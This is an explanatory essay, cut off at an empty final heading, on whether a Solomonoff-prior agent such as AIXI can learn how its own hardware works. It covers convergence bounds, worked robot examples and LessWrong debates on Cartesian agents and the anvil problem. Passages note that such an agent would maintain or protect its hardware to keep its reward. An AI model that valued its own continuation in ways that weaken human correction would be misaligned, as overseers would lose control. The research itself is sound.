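# Can an agent with a Solomonoff prior learn how its own hardware works and correct false beliefs about its own mind?

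## The question and the agent it is asked about

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. It describes an ideal reasoner that considers every hypothesis a computer program can express, gives shorter programs more weight, and updates those weights as data come in. In 2000 Marcus Hutter combined the theory with decision theory to define AIXI, an ideal agent that acts as well as predicts. Strong theorems describe how well such reasoners learn about the world outside them. Researchers disagree on whether the same theorems apply to learning about the machine that does the reasoning.

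Suppose a warehouse robot starts out believing that its memory never fails, so it expects to read back every number exactly as it stored it. The belief is false, because some of the memory cells flip above a certain temperature. One hot afternoon the robot counts 12 boxes on a shelf and stores the number. A single bit flips, and an hour later the robot reads back 76. It returns to the shelf and counts 12 boxes again. Will enough evidence of this kind correct the belief?

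At least two explanations fit. Either heat corrupts the memory, or the shelf really held 76 boxes and 64 of them have since gone. A robot that is certain of its memory can only choose among explanations like the second, absurd as it sounds, and may conclude that boxes vanish in hot weather. Data can outweigh the robot's belief that its memory is reliable if that belief is one hypothesis among several, but not if the robot's design rules out the alternative.

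### Hypotheses and their weights

Bayes' rule makes the difference exact. It gives the probability of a hypothesis *h* after data *D* as

$$P(h \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(D \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

where *P(h)* is the prior, the probability of *h* before any data. Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, works through a small case. A coin has two heads, or two tails, or is fair, and each possibility starts at 1/3. After four heads in a row the two-headed coin stands at 16/17 and the fair coin at 1/17, while the two-tailed coin is out. To predict the next toss, a Bayesian averages the predictions of all the hypotheses with these weights, which gives 33/34 for another head. Such a weighted sum of predictions is a Bayesian mixture.

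Now suppose the list omits the two-headed coin from the start. The fair coin then has probability 1 after four heads and still has it after a hundred, so the predictor still assigns probability 1/2 to heads on the next toss. Evidence cannot raise the probability of a hypothesis that starts at zero. For the same reason, the robot that is certain of its memory cannot learn that its memory is wrong.

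Solomonoff's remedy was to leave no computable hypothesis off the list. A computable hypothesis is a program that generates the data, or that calculates how probable each continuation of the data is. "All heads" is one, and so is a simulation of a warehouse with a robot in it. To weigh them, imagine a universal computer *U* that runs a program made of random coin flips. The Solomonoff prior of a string *x* is the probability that the output begins with *x*:

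$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The sum runs over the programs *p* whose output starts with *x*, and ℓ(*p*) is the length of *p* in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a program ten bits longer than another gets about a thousandth of the weight. In Legg's illustration, a program that prints 1s forever fits on one short line of code, while a program for the digits of π is at least ten times as long. The prior therefore gives much more weight to the row of 1s. The computer *U* is the reference machine. Replacing *U* with another universal computer changes the length of the shortest program for a string by at most a fixed number of bits, because universal computers can simulate one another.

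A second construction starts from the hypotheses themselves and agrees with the first up to a constant factor:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x)$$

Here each ν is a hypothesis, and *K*(ν), its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that specifies it. This form shows that the Solomonoff prior is a Bayesian mixture over a very large class of hypotheses. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that its predictions converge on the true probabilities whenever a computable process produces the data. The proof requires a grain of truth, meaning that the mixture gives positive weight to the process that produces the data. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) applies the same caution to agents that act, which typically do well only if the true environment is in their hypothesis class.

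Not every member of the class is a probability distribution in the strict sense. A program can print a few symbols and then compute forever without printing another, and no general method can tell in advance which programs will do so. Suppose a hypothesis gives the string 01 a probability of 0.5, the string 010 a probability of 0.3 and the string 011 a probability of 0.1. The missing 0.1 belongs to output that stops after 01. A semimeasure is a probability assignment that permits such a shortfall:

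$$\nu(x) \ge \nu(x0) + \nu(x1)$$

An ordinary distribution would require equality. The prior covers any lower semicomputable semimeasure, meaning one that a program can approximate from below with estimates that never decrease.

### How AIXI chooses

Unlike a pure predictor, AIXI also acts on its environment. In each cycle the agent takes an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. The agent aims to maximize its total reward. In one of Legg's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. The guess is the action, the way the coins land is the observation, and the reward is a dollar for a correct guess.

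The hypotheses change accordingly. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) defines a computable environment as something that takes in actions and outputs perceptions. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) adds the requirement that an environment be chronological, so that no percept depends on an action still to come. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, then writes the agent's choice in cycle *k* in one line:

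$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \big(r_k + \cdots + r_m\big) \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum adds up the weights of every environment program *q* that, given the actions from *a*₁ to *a*ₘ, would output exactly the listed observations *o* and rewards *r*. The list includes the percepts already received, so any program that would have output a different percept is excluded, and this is the only way AIXI learns. The large brackets hold the total reward from now until the last cycle, *m*. The alternating sums and maxima run through the possible futures, averaging over the percepts, which come from the environment, and taking the best of the actions, which come from the agent. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that the result is optimal in the sense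 that no other agent has a higher expected reward under this prior, though some may do better in a particular environment.

Suppose AIXI controls a robot that can go left or right in each of two cycles. Two environment programs fit the data so far, one 10 bits long and the other 11, so the shorter one has twice the weight. Under the shorter program, left always gives a reward of 1 and right gives 0. Under the longer program, right gives 1 and left gives 0. The expected reward for the first action is therefore 2/3 for left and 1/3 for right. Either action reveals which program is true, so the robot is certain to get a reward of 1 in the second cycle. The expected total is 5/3 for going left first and 4/3 for going right first, so AIXI goes left.

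Now suppose the left aisle runs past a furnace, and the heat corrupts the robot's memory so badly that it picks its second action at random. That action earns 1/2 instead of 1. The true value of going left falls to 7/6, which is less than the 4/3 for going right, but the formula still returns "left". The formula takes a maximum over the second action, and no program *q* can change that, because these programs take the actions as input and determine only the percepts. An environment program can describe a fault in the motors, however, because the processor still sends out the right action and the error occurs afterwards.

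### What the formula takes as given

The furnace case combines three things that a robot might learn about itself. The first is the physics of its computer, for instance that memory cells of this make leak charge when hot. The second is how the world can alter the computer, whether through heat, a technician with new software or a hammer, and what the robot would perceive afterwards. The third is how its own program will behave, meaning which action it will actually output tomorrow on the hardware as it is then.

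AIXI can model the physics of its chip as it models anything else. A program *q* that simulates the warehouse may also simulate the robot's circuit board, and it gains weight if it predicts what the robot's camera shows of that board better than rival programs do. *q* can also model alterations to the hardware, to the extent that they affect the agent's percepts. AIXI does not, however, treat its own future actions as uncertain. Legg writes that the future actions of the optimal agent for a known environment are "just a series of value maximising actions", and AIXI is the same agent with a Solomonoff-type mixture in place of the known environment.

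*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) depicts the agent and its environment as separate computers that share one tape for actions and one for percepts. They do their private calculations on "mutually inaccessible work tapes", so nothing in the environment can reach the agent's own workings. This is false for the robot, whose memory is part of the warehouse and warms up with it.

A Cartesian agent is one whose model of the world leaves out the process that chooses its own actions. The name alludes to René Descartes, who held that mind and body are separate substances. In *Naturalized Induction*, Bensinger describes Cartesian reasoners as assuming a strict boundary between themselves and their environments, and gives Solomonoff induction as the standard example. An embedded agent is a physical part of the world it models, and that world can change it. "Cartesian" describes an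 agent's model and "embedded" describes its situation, so any physical machine that ran an approximation of AIXI would be both.

To predict the robot's percepts, a hypothesis needs a bridge rule as well as a physical model that includes the robot. The bridge rule specifies which physical events are the agent's observations and actions. For example, it might specify that the observation is "green" when eight particular transistors behind the camera hold the pattern 00101100. Without a bridge rule, a complete physical simulation of the warehouse would give the charge on every transistor in the robot but predict no percepts, because it would not identify which charges are the percepts. In *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* Bensinger points to the risk that a rule that works for one kind of brain will fail once the brain's owner extends its vision onto new hardware. A bridge rule also takes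 bits to write down, so including one lowers a hypothesis's weight in the Solomonoff prior, as any other added bits would.

### The bounded version

No computer can run AIXI. The last sum in its formula ranges over infinitely many programs, and no procedure can determine for every one of them whether it will ever produce the required output. Hutter notes that for a finite lifetime the actions are limit-computable, which means a machine can keep revising its answer and will eventually stay on the right one, but there is no general way to tell when it has. Because AIXI's hypotheses are all computable, none of them reproduces its incomputable choices exactly.

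Hutter's bounded version of AIXI, AIXItl, considers only decision programs of at most *l* bits that run for at most *t* steps per cycle. Each program proposes an action and estimates the future reward, and AIXItl excludes any program without a formal proof that it never overestimates. AIXItl then takes the action with the highest estimate. Hutter gives its computation time as on the order of *t* · 2^*l*. For programs of 100 bits, the second factor is about 10³⁰, so AIXItl is computable but impractical, and it needs vastly more time than any of the programs it compares. The programs estimate reward under the same mixture that AIXI uses, so AIXItl keeps AIXI's Cartesian boundary.

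### Origins of the dispute

Hutter first presented AIXI and its bounded version, AIXItl, in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. The best-known objection came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher. According to *Anvil Problem*, a wiki entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, he held that both agents would eventually drop an anvil on their own heads to see what happens, since neither can conceive of an outside event that changes its own computation. Rob Bensinger developed the criticism in a series of LessWrong posts in 2013 and 2014. The first, *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, posed the problem of "naturalized induction", which is to find a way of learning that lets a reasoner treat its own computations as processes in the world. In *The Problem with AIXI*, he argued that Solomonoff induction fails as a foundation for AI because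 it is Cartesian, not because it is incomputable. AIXI researchers replied that full self-understanding may be impossible for any agent, and that AIXI does learn how its percepts depend on what it has done and seen. They added that no learner, human or otherwise, knows about anvils before meeting one. Hutter had already remarked in 2003 that a robot whose reward drops when its hardware malfunctions will maintain itself to keep the reward up. Much of this exchange was informal. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) set out to define the alleged failures precisely and prove that they occur, chiefly for a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions as well as its percepts.

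## The convergence argument, premise by premise

Whether AIXI can learn about its own machine depends on whether that machine meets the conditions of Solomonoff's convergence theorem. The proof is a few lines long and uses each condition at a specific step.

### Dominance and the error bound

Hutter, in *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences*, proves the result for any finite or countable list of hypotheses. Let μ stand for the process that really produces the data, and *w* for its weight in the mixture ξ. The mixture is a sum of terms, none of them negative, and one of those terms is *w* times μ. The whole sum is therefore at least as large as that one term:

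$$\xi(x) \ge w\,\mu(x) \quad \text{for every string } x$$

This property is called dominance. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, treats "dominance" and "grain of truth" as synonyms. If *w* is 1/1,000, the mixture gives every string at least a thousandth of its true probability, however long the string is.

The next step puts the shortfall on a logarithmic scale and averages it over the data that μ might produce. For strings of length *n*, the result is the relative entropy:

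$$D_n = \sum_{x\,:\,\ell(x)=n} \mu(x)\,\ln\frac{\mu(x)}{\xi(x)} \le \ln\frac{1}{w}$$

Dominance implies that the ratio μ(*x*)/ξ(*x*) is at most 1/*w* for every string *x*, so the average of its logarithm is at most ln(1/*w*). This bound does not depend on *n*, so it holds however long the agent predicts.

The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, each given the symbols before it, so the logarithm of that probability is a sum. *D*ₙ is therefore a sum of *n* terms, one for each prediction. Each term is the expected relative entropy between the true probabilities for the next symbol and the mixture's.

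Squared differences are easier to picture than relative entropy, and they are never larger. For any true probabilities *y* and forecasts *z* over the same symbols,

$$\sum_i (y_i - z_i)^2 \le \sum_i y_i \ln\frac{y_i}{z_i}$$

If a coin is fair and a forecaster gives heads a probability of 0.9, the left side is 0.32 and the right side is about 0.51. Applying the inequality to every prediction gives the error bound:

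$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbf{E} \sum_{a} \big(\xi(a \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(a \mid x_{<t})\big)^2 \le \ln\frac{1}{w}$$

Here *a* runs over the possible next symbols, *x*₍<ₜ₎ is the data before step *t*, and **E** is the average under the true process. An infinite sum of non-negative terms is finite only if the terms shrink towards zero, so the mixture's predictions converge on the true probabilities with probability 1. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* calls Solomonoff's original version the key result that justifies using his method on long sequences of low complexity.

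In the Solomonoff prior, a hypothesis of *K* bits has a weight of about 2^−*K*, which makes the bound *K* ln 2. If the true hypothesis takes 200 bits on the chosen reference machine, the expected total squared error over an infinite lifetime is at most about 139. Legg gives a figure half as large because his formula counts the error for only one of the two binary symbols. A prediction that is off by 0.1 for a binary symbol adds 0.02 to the total, so the agent can expect to make fewer than 7,000 predictions that bad.

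Hutter's proof uses ordinary probability distributions, and he notes that semimeasures need a different normalisation. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2007) states the same bound for the Solomonoff prior if the true process is a computable distribution in the strict sense.

Legg's three coins can be used to check the bound. The two-headed coin has a prior probability of 1/3, so if it is the true coin, the bound is ln 3, or about 1.10. The mixture gives heads a probability of 1/2 on the first toss, then 5/6, 9/10 and 17/18 on the next three. The squared errors, summed over heads and tails, are 0.5, 0.056, 0.02 and 0.006 for these tosses, and over infinitely many tosses they add up to about 0.58, which is below the bound.

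The same reasoning limits the number of wrong guesses. Leike gives a short argument for deterministic data. If the mixture's best guess is wrong, the mixture gave the right symbol a probability of at most 1/2, so each mistake at least halves the mixture's probability for the data so far. Dominance keeps that probability at or above 2^−200 for a 200-bit truth, so the mixture can make at most 200 mistakes. With random data, even a predictor that knows the true process makes mistakes, and Hutter bounds how many more the mixture makes on average. If the predictor that knows the true process makes 10,000 mistakes, the expected excess is at most about 2,500, or 25 percent. At a million mistakes, it is at most 2.4 percent.

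### An example with faulty memory

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose the warehouse robot weighs two hypotheses about its memory. Under hypothesis A, one read in 1,000 returns a wrong number, and under hypothesis B, one in 100 does. B is 40 bits longer, so the prior favours A by 2^40 to 1, or about a trillion to one. After each read, the robot counts the boxes again and receives the result of this check as a percept. Suppose also that reads fail independently and that B is true.

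Leike writes the weight of a hypothesis after data *x* as its prior weight times the ratio of its probability for *x* to the mixture's. Dividing B's weight by A's cancels the mixture, and in bits the odds are

$$\log_2 \frac{w(B \mid x)}{w(A \mid x)} = -40 + \log_2 \frac{B(x)}{A(x)}$$

A failed read is ten times as probable under B as under A, so it moves the odds 3.32 bits towards B. A good read is slightly more probable under A, at 0.999 against 0.99, and moves the odds 0.0131 bits back. Since one read in 100 fails, the average movement per read is

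$$0.01 \log_2 \frac{0.01}{0.001} + 0.99 \log_2 \frac{0.99}{0.999} \approx 0.0203 \text{ bits}$$

B therefore catches up with A after roughly 2,000 reads, of which about 20 have failed. Another 500 reads put it ahead by about a thousand to one. The timing depends a good deal on luck. If only 15 of the first 2,000 reads fail, the odds have moved 24 bits toward B and A is still well ahead, whereas 25 failures would move them 57 bits.

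Until B's posterior weight catches up with A's, the robot predicts much as it would if it were sure of A, and puts the chance of a failure near 0.001 instead of 0.01. This adds only 0.00016 of squared error per read. Over nearly 2,000 reads under the false belief, the total is about 0.32, and the lifetime limit is 139 if B is 200 bits long. The squared-error bound alone would allow the same mistake for more than 850,000 reads. The limit from relative entropy is tighter, about 9,900 reads, because relative entropy gives much more weight to occasions when something happens that the robot considered nearly impossible. A false belief about rare faults can thus last a long time without violating the theorem.

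### What converges

The mixture's probability for the next percept, given the percepts so far, converges to the true probability. Using a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, Leike shows that if a computable process produces the data, the Solomonoff prior's beliefs also converge to the true probabilities for statements about the whole infinite future, such as "no read will ever fail again". The theorem covers only statements about data, so it doesn't apply to a fault in a memory cell that never affects a percept.

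For an agent whose hypotheses take its actions as input, Wyeth and Hutter require dominance to hold for each sequence of actions. The proof then holds for the actions the agent takes. Leike concludes that an agent learns the value of its own policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. The argument implies nothing about actions the agent does not take. If the robot always avoids the aisle by the furnace, it may believe forever that the heat there is harmless to its memory, and its predictions will still converge.

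The agent also doesn't need to identify one true program to predict accurately. If two programs give every string the same probability, updating on data multiplies both weights by the same factor, so a program that starts with 32 times the weight of the other keeps that ratio. Leike discusses minimum description length, a method that always predicts with a single hypothesis, the one that gives the shortest combined code for itself and the data. If the true hypothesis is among those considered, the method's predictions converge, but the hypothesis it selects can change infinitely often.

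Guessing well is an even weaker achievement, because it doesn't require accurate probabilities. In another of Leike's cases, a coin lands heads a third of the time, but a predictor is convinced the rate is a quarter. It always guesses tails, as someone who knew the true rate would, so it makes no more mistakes than that person and never corrects its belief. Similarly, a robot that believes its fault rate is one in 1,000 when it is one in 100 would do as well as one that knew the true rate if it only had to guess whether the next read will fail. The error bound is stricter than a count of wrong guesses because it applies to the probabilities themselves.

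### Why the bound gives no date

The bound limits the total error, but not when it occurs. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, lists "strong total and future bounds" among the merits of Solomonoff's method, but only weak bounds for any single moment. Chernov and colleagues attribute the weak bounds to the breadth of the hypothesis class. For simple hypotheses, such as that each observation is an independent draw from one distribution, the error after *n* observations typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. But a class that contains every computable process also contains processes that change without warning at any given step.

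Their proof of one of the lemmas uses such a process. It outputs *l* zeros and then ones forever. If a zero is a good memory read and a one is a failure, this describes a chip that works for *l* reads and fails on every read after that. The true hypothesis is in the class from the start, but until the chip breaks, it makes the same predictions as the shorter hypothesis that the chip never fails. The mixture's probability for a failure at the read where the chip breaks is at most about 2^−*K*(*l*), where *K*(*l*) is the number of bits needed to specify *l*. For most numbers near a million, *K*(*l*) is about 20 bits or more, so the probability is around one in a million or less, up to a constant factor. A long run of good reads doesn't help the robot predict the break. The total error still stays within the bound because the large errors are confined to a few reads.

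For deterministic data, *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes the convergence as rapid, because the error at step *t* is below 1/*t* at all but a vanishing fraction of steps. Leike points out that it is also slower than any computable function. The two statements are compatible because the larger errors fall on rare steps. But the robot cannot use any computable schedule to work out how small all its remaining errors will be from a given read onwards.

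Past data can still tighten the bound on future errors. Chernov and colleagues show that the expected future error depends mainly on how many more bits are needed to specify the true process given the data so far, and to a lesser extent on the length of those data. In their example, a sequence repeats one picture of 512 by 512 pixels. The picture may hold more than six million bits, so the original bound is in the millions, but once the agent has seen it, the bound on the remaining error is a small constant. Similarly, if the robot came across an accurate specification of its memory chips, that could greatly reduce the error it still has to expect.

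### The argument for the agent's own hardware

Applied to the agent's own machine, the theorem supports the following argument.

1. The hardware leaves traces in the percepts.
2. The truth about the hardware has positive weight in the prior.
3. The data, including the actions, come from a process in the hypothesis class.
4. The agent survives and runs informative tests.
5. The agent carries out the updating correctly.

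Therefore, the agent's predictions about its hardware converge on the true probabilities, and a false belief about the hardware has less and less influence on those predictions.

**Traces in the percepts.** Evidence separates two hypotheses only if they give different probabilities to what the agent perceives. The robot's 2,000 reads were informative because it counted the boxes again after each one. If it never recounted, and the failures had no other effect on its percepts, A and B would give every percept the same probability, and the odds would stay at a trillion to one. If the robot recounted after one read in ten and learned nothing from the rest, it would take about 20,000 reads to bring A and B to even odds.

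**Positive weight.** The proof uses the weight *w* in its first step, and the final bound is ln(1/*w*). A small weight only delays learning. If B were 1,000 bits longer than A instead of 40, B would catch up with A after about 49,000 reads. If the weight is zero, the bound is infinite and the theorem no longer limits the error. Hutter considers the condition weak for a class that contains every computable distribution, because he takes all valid physical theories to be computable in a probabilistic sense.

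**A process in the class.** The robot's percepts depend not only on its memory chips but also on the shelves, workers and changing light that its camera shows. The theorem applies to the process that generates all of these percepts. If every hypothesis gets the lighting wrong, one with the wrong fault rate might fit the whole stream best because it happens to offset some of the lighting error.

Leike gives an extreme example of data from outside the class, a sequence that always continues with whichever of two symbols the predictor considers less likely. The predictor is then wrong at least half the time, forever. If the predictor is the Solomonoff prior, the sequence is incomputable, since producing it requires the prior's own values, and the convergence theorem does not apply. The prior predicts well whenever the data is in the class, but it can also predict some data outside the class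 well. If reads failed independently at a rate that no program could compute, the prior would still predict well at all but a vanishing fraction of steps, because computable rates come arbitrarily close to the true one.

The premise mentions actions because some agents must predict them. AIXI takes its actions as given, so its hypotheses only need to cover percepts. An agent that treats actions and percepts as one stream of data also needs the process that chooses its actions to be in the class. AIXI's own choices are incomputable, so they are not in the class, and Wyeth and Hutter show that predictions of even a very simple environment can fail to converge when an adversary picks the actions.

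**Survival and informative tests.** The error bound sums over an endless series of predictions, but an actual agent may stop early. If a forklift crushes the robot after 500 reads, the odds have moved only about 10 bits, and B is still a billion to one behind. The odds also stay there if the robot survives but stops checking. The program has to survive as well as the body. If a technician installs different software, the robot may keep driving around the warehouse, but the updates that the proof describes have ended.

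The tests must also be relevant to the belief. If the memory fails only in the heat, no number of reads in a cool aisle will change the odds. Leike warns that exploration gives up reward the agent could have now and may lead it into a trap it can't recover from. This is a problem for an agent that studies its own hardware, because the test that would reveal a fault may also destroy the machine.

**Correct updating.** The theorem assumes that the mixture's probabilities are updated exactly by Bayes' rule. No physical machine can do this with the Solomonoff prior, but there are computable substitutes with weaker guarantees. Leike discusses one called the speed prior, which also penalises programs for long running times. It covers processes whose probabilities can be estimated in a reasonable time, and its bound on extra mistakes grows slowly with the amount of data instead of staying fixed.

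A robot that could compute the update exactly would still have to store the result. Suppose it keeps a tally of how many bits the odds have moved toward B, and stores the tally in the memory it is testing. After 2,000 reads the tally is 40, which is 101000 in binary. If the first digit flips, the robot reads 8 and loses 32 of its 40 bits of evidence for B. If it reads the tally once per update and one read in 100 is faulty, it will misread the tally about 20 times before the odds are due to reach even.

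## What observations can reveal about the agent's own machine

The robot could discover its faulty reads because the boxes were still on the shelf and it could count them again. The convergence argument works only if the agent's percepts also contain evidence about the rest of its machine. AIXI's defenders think ordinary observation is enough to provide that evidence. Bensinger accepts that an agent could make most of the observations they describe, but he denies that AIXI would draw the right conclusion about itself.

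### Watching oneself act

In a comment on *The Problem with AIXI*, Cole Wyeth roughly summarized Hutter's view of the anvil objection, based on a discussion with him. On this account, the problem will not matter in practice because an agent will form a model of itself by using its camera to watch itself act, much as someone writing on paper can read the words and see the hand that holds the pen.

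One environment program might list, command by command, how the robot's camera picture changes. Another might describe an arm below the camera that moves when the robot sends a command. Once the robot has moved its arm a few thousand times, the program with the arm is far shorter than the list, so the Solomonoff prior gives it far more weight. Wyeth cautions that AIXI compresses the results of its actions but perhaps not the actions themselves, and that its model of the hardware may leave out the part that produces and stores those actions.

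A scanner might let the agent observe its own circuits. *The Problem with AIXI* is a dialogue between Bensinger and Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI, who points out that Hutter's equations do not restrict what the sensors measure. Xia proposes building AIXItl and sweeping a scanner over its transistors, so that it receives a 0 or a 1 for the state of each. With both a camera and the scanner, the agent could learn which patterns in its circuits go with which events in the room. In a shorter version of the dialogue, the trainers also alter the hardware deliberately. For example, they stick a magnet to one of the agent's fuses and let the agent see its right arm slow down.

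If the warehouse robot recounted the boxes after only one read in ten, a scanner that reported every failure would let it gather evidence ten times as fast.

The commenter dankane imagined an agent that finds a large computer, BRAIN, whose outputs always match its own. The agent may suspect that BRAIN causes all the effects its own outputs seem to have. It tests this by making a trivial change to BRAIN that should make the two outputs differ at a moment when nothing is at stake. It would not drop an anvil on BRAIN, because that would do serious damage if the suspicion were true. If the test confirms the suspicion, the agent has a reason to improve BRAIN's hardware, since better outputs from BRAIN bring more reward.

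In the thread under *The Problem with AIXI*, another commenter, itaibn0, imagined the agent spread over several machines in different places that share their data. When the agent loses a machine, it can no longer see or act in that place. It observes this loss through the remaining machines, as an ordinary percept, so it can learn that the machines matter. A commenter called lmm objected that the agent might learn only that destroying a certain building makes New York go black, and so have no reason to treat the machine inside differently from any useful ally. itaibn0 replied that an ally merely helps the agent, whereas the machine's actions correlate with the agent's own output signal. An ally that always reported truthfully and carried out every request would deserve the same care as a part of the agent. The example assumes that the machines stay connected. itaibn0 conceded that if someone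 cut the cables, the agent would split into several, and it would be unclear whether it could learn to behave reasonably.

### What a memory sensor leaves open

Bensinger called the story about BRAIN a reasonable scenario. He expects AIXI to study BRAIN as it would a shovel or a remote-controlled robot, and to find ways to improve it. But he wrote that BRAIN "will always be just a tool", and that AIXI will not expect any change to BRAIN to destroy AIXI's own inputs, outputs or working memory. Wyeth and Hutter report a common comparison between AIXI and a person playing a video game, who sees the game only on a screen and acts only by pressing buttons. The player can learn exactly how an injury slows the character down without ever expecting the injury to affect his own judgement.

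Bensinger's reply about the scanner is similar. AIXI may predict the readings of a sensor pointed at its memory cells, but it still assumes that its future actions will result from updating on its present memories. In AIXI's formula, the action at each future cycle is the best one given all past actions and percepts, but a real robot acts on whatever its memory holds at the time. If the robot has counted 12 boxes, and the scanner lets it predict that a failing cell will turn the 12 into 76, its plan for the next hour will still assume that it acts on the 12.

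dankane answered that AIXI does not need to expect its inputs to end. If it expects that damage to BRAIN would stop its outputs from affecting its inputs, that is reason enough to be careful. The answer works for damage that cuts the agent off from the world. It does not cover damage that leaves the connection intact and corrupts the choice of action.

### Whether the hypothesis is already in the class

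A commenter called Cyan argued that if naturalized induction is a computer program, AIXI's hypothesis space contains it by definition. Xia makes the same point in the dialogue, saying that AIXI can think anything that a computable agent can think. Bensinger replied that AIXI can entertain "every physical hypothesis, but not every indexical hypothesis". An indexical hypothesis says where in the world the reasoner is, like a "you are here" mark on a map. One of AIXI's programs may simulate a scientist who knows everything about AIXI's hardware, but no program represents AIXI as "me". Bensinger doubted that the useful expert programs would have a reasonable prior weight, though he did not claim that they are missing from the hypothesis space.

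The commenter V_V described a program of the kind Cyan had in mind. It carries out the agent's next action, ignores all later ones and passes control to a subroutine called AGENT, which represents the agent's body inside the simulated world. If the next action damages AGENT, the program predicts less reward.

Bensinger also posted comments from three anonymous AIXI researchers, one of whom argued that AIXI can learn about any computable interference with its actions. Suppose that after cycle 718, something in the robot makes its right arm stretch out when AIXI chooses the left. AIXI will believe that it chose the left arm, and it will see the right arm move. An environment that includes this switch is computable, so it is already in the class of environments AIXI considers. The same is true of any computable distortion of what the sensors report. The researcher added that computable agents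 cannot understand incomputable distortions either.

This argument applies to the robot at the furnace, which went left because the formula assumed that its second action would be a good one. Suppose both of its environment programs had a rule that after a trip down the left aisle, the second command has no effect and a coin flip decides where the robot goes. AIXI would then value going left at 2/3 + 1/2 = 7/6 and going right at 4/3, so it would correctly go right. It can therefore represent the consequences of a faulty processor by treating the fault as if it were in the motors.

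Whether AIXI would learn the rule depends on where the robot reads the record of its own actions. If the record shows each choice before the heat scrambles it, then on about half of its hot trips the robot will see itself do something it did not choose. The first such mismatch rules out an environment in which commands always work.

If the record shows the action after the scrambling, the evidence counts against a fault even though there is one. Whenever the record shows "left", the robot goes left. An ordinary environment gives this a probability of 1, while the coin-flip environment gives it only 1/2. The fault hypothesis therefore loses one bit on every hot trip, and after 20 trips its odds have fallen by a factor of about a million. Half of the recorded actions were bad choices, but AIXI learns nothing from that because it takes its actions as given. The researcher's example works because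 AIXI's record shows the action it chose, before any interference.

Another of the anonymous researchers expected an embodied AIXI to observe parts of its body and model them well enough to speculate about modifying itself. AIXI cannot model another AIXI perfectly, but its approximations would become increasingly accurate. The researcher wrote that humans will never fully understand themselves either, and do not need to for most thoughts about self-modification. The exceptions are fundamental questions like those Kurt Gödel raised about systems that reason about themselves. The researcher also thought verbal arguments are seldom conclusive here and asked for more formal work. The remaining researcher wrote mainly about exploration.

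### Two hypotheses with the same predictions

The dispute can be reduced to two hypotheses. The physical hypothesis is that this computer produces the agent's actions. The outside-mind hypothesis is that a mind outside the physical world produces them and this computer copies them. Call their probability assignments *P* and *O*, and suppose that they give the same probability to every sequence of percepts *x*. Then Bayes' rule gives

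$$\frac{w(P \mid x)}{w(O \mid x)} = \frac{w(P)}{w(O)} \cdot \frac{P(x)}{O(x)} = \frac{w(P)}{w(O)}$$

Both hypotheses assign the same probability to the data, so their odds stay at the prior ratio. If the physical hypothesis is 20 bits shorter, it is favored by about a million to one both before and after a year of scanner readings, and if it is 20 bits longer, it is disfavored by the same odds throughout. Either outcome is consistent with the error bound, because the two hypotheses make the same errors.

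The answer then depends on which hypothesis is shorter. According to Bensinger, for every program that treats the agent as physical, simpler ones match the same past data but then make non-physical predictions. Cyan had the opposite intuition, that a program needs extra bits to exempt one chunk of the universe from the ordinary laws. itaibn0 pointed out that every program with any weight must single out that chunk anyway, to connect it to the agent's percepts and actions. None of them calculated the programs' lengths.

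*AIXI and Existential Despair*, a post on LessWrong, considers an approximation of AIXI in an indestructible box with one input wire and one output wire. One model of the world puts the agent's outputs on the output wire and simulates physics from there. A simpler model ignores those outputs, because its simulation of physics already includes the agent's computer and what it puts on the wire. The first model must also specify how the outputs control the wire, which takes 10,000 bits by the post's optimistic estimate. The odds in favour of the purely physical model are then more than 10³⁰¹⁰ to one, and no percept will change them, because both models predict the inputs perfectly.

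Trying an unusual action does not help the agent tell the two models apart. The computer carries out that action too, so a simulation of the computer predicts it. The models differ only about actions the agent does not take, and *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) notes that AIXI generally does not learn the value of those actions.

The difference still affects what the agent does. A model that ignores the agent's outputs gives every action the same value, so it doesn't affect which action the agent chooses. Even if such a model has 99.9 percent of the weight, the remaining 0.1 percent determines the choice, and it may contain some very odd models. The post describes one in which a particular string of 19 bits earns a large reward. An agent might try that string, get nothing and move on to the next. One commenter objected that each such model has an equally simple counterpart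 in which the same string reduces reward, so the two cancel. The post had already called it "outlandishly unlikely" that all the odd models would cancel.

Another objection to the 10,000 bits is that AIXI's programs receive its actions as input, so a program needs no bits to explain them. The exact AIXI's choices are also incomputable, so no program could simulate them, and the comparison applies only to approximations that run on a physical computer.

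Even an approximation cannot fully simulate the world that contains it. The post suggests that it could therefore check far fewer of the purely physical model's predictions. Suppose it can check one output bit in ten and treats the others as coin flips. The physical model then loses an average of 0.9 bits per output bit, and its 10,000-bit lead is gone after about 11,000 output bits. If the agent could see the circuits driving the output wire, it could check the physical model much more often, and the rival model would lose most of its advantage.

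### Tests that would separate them

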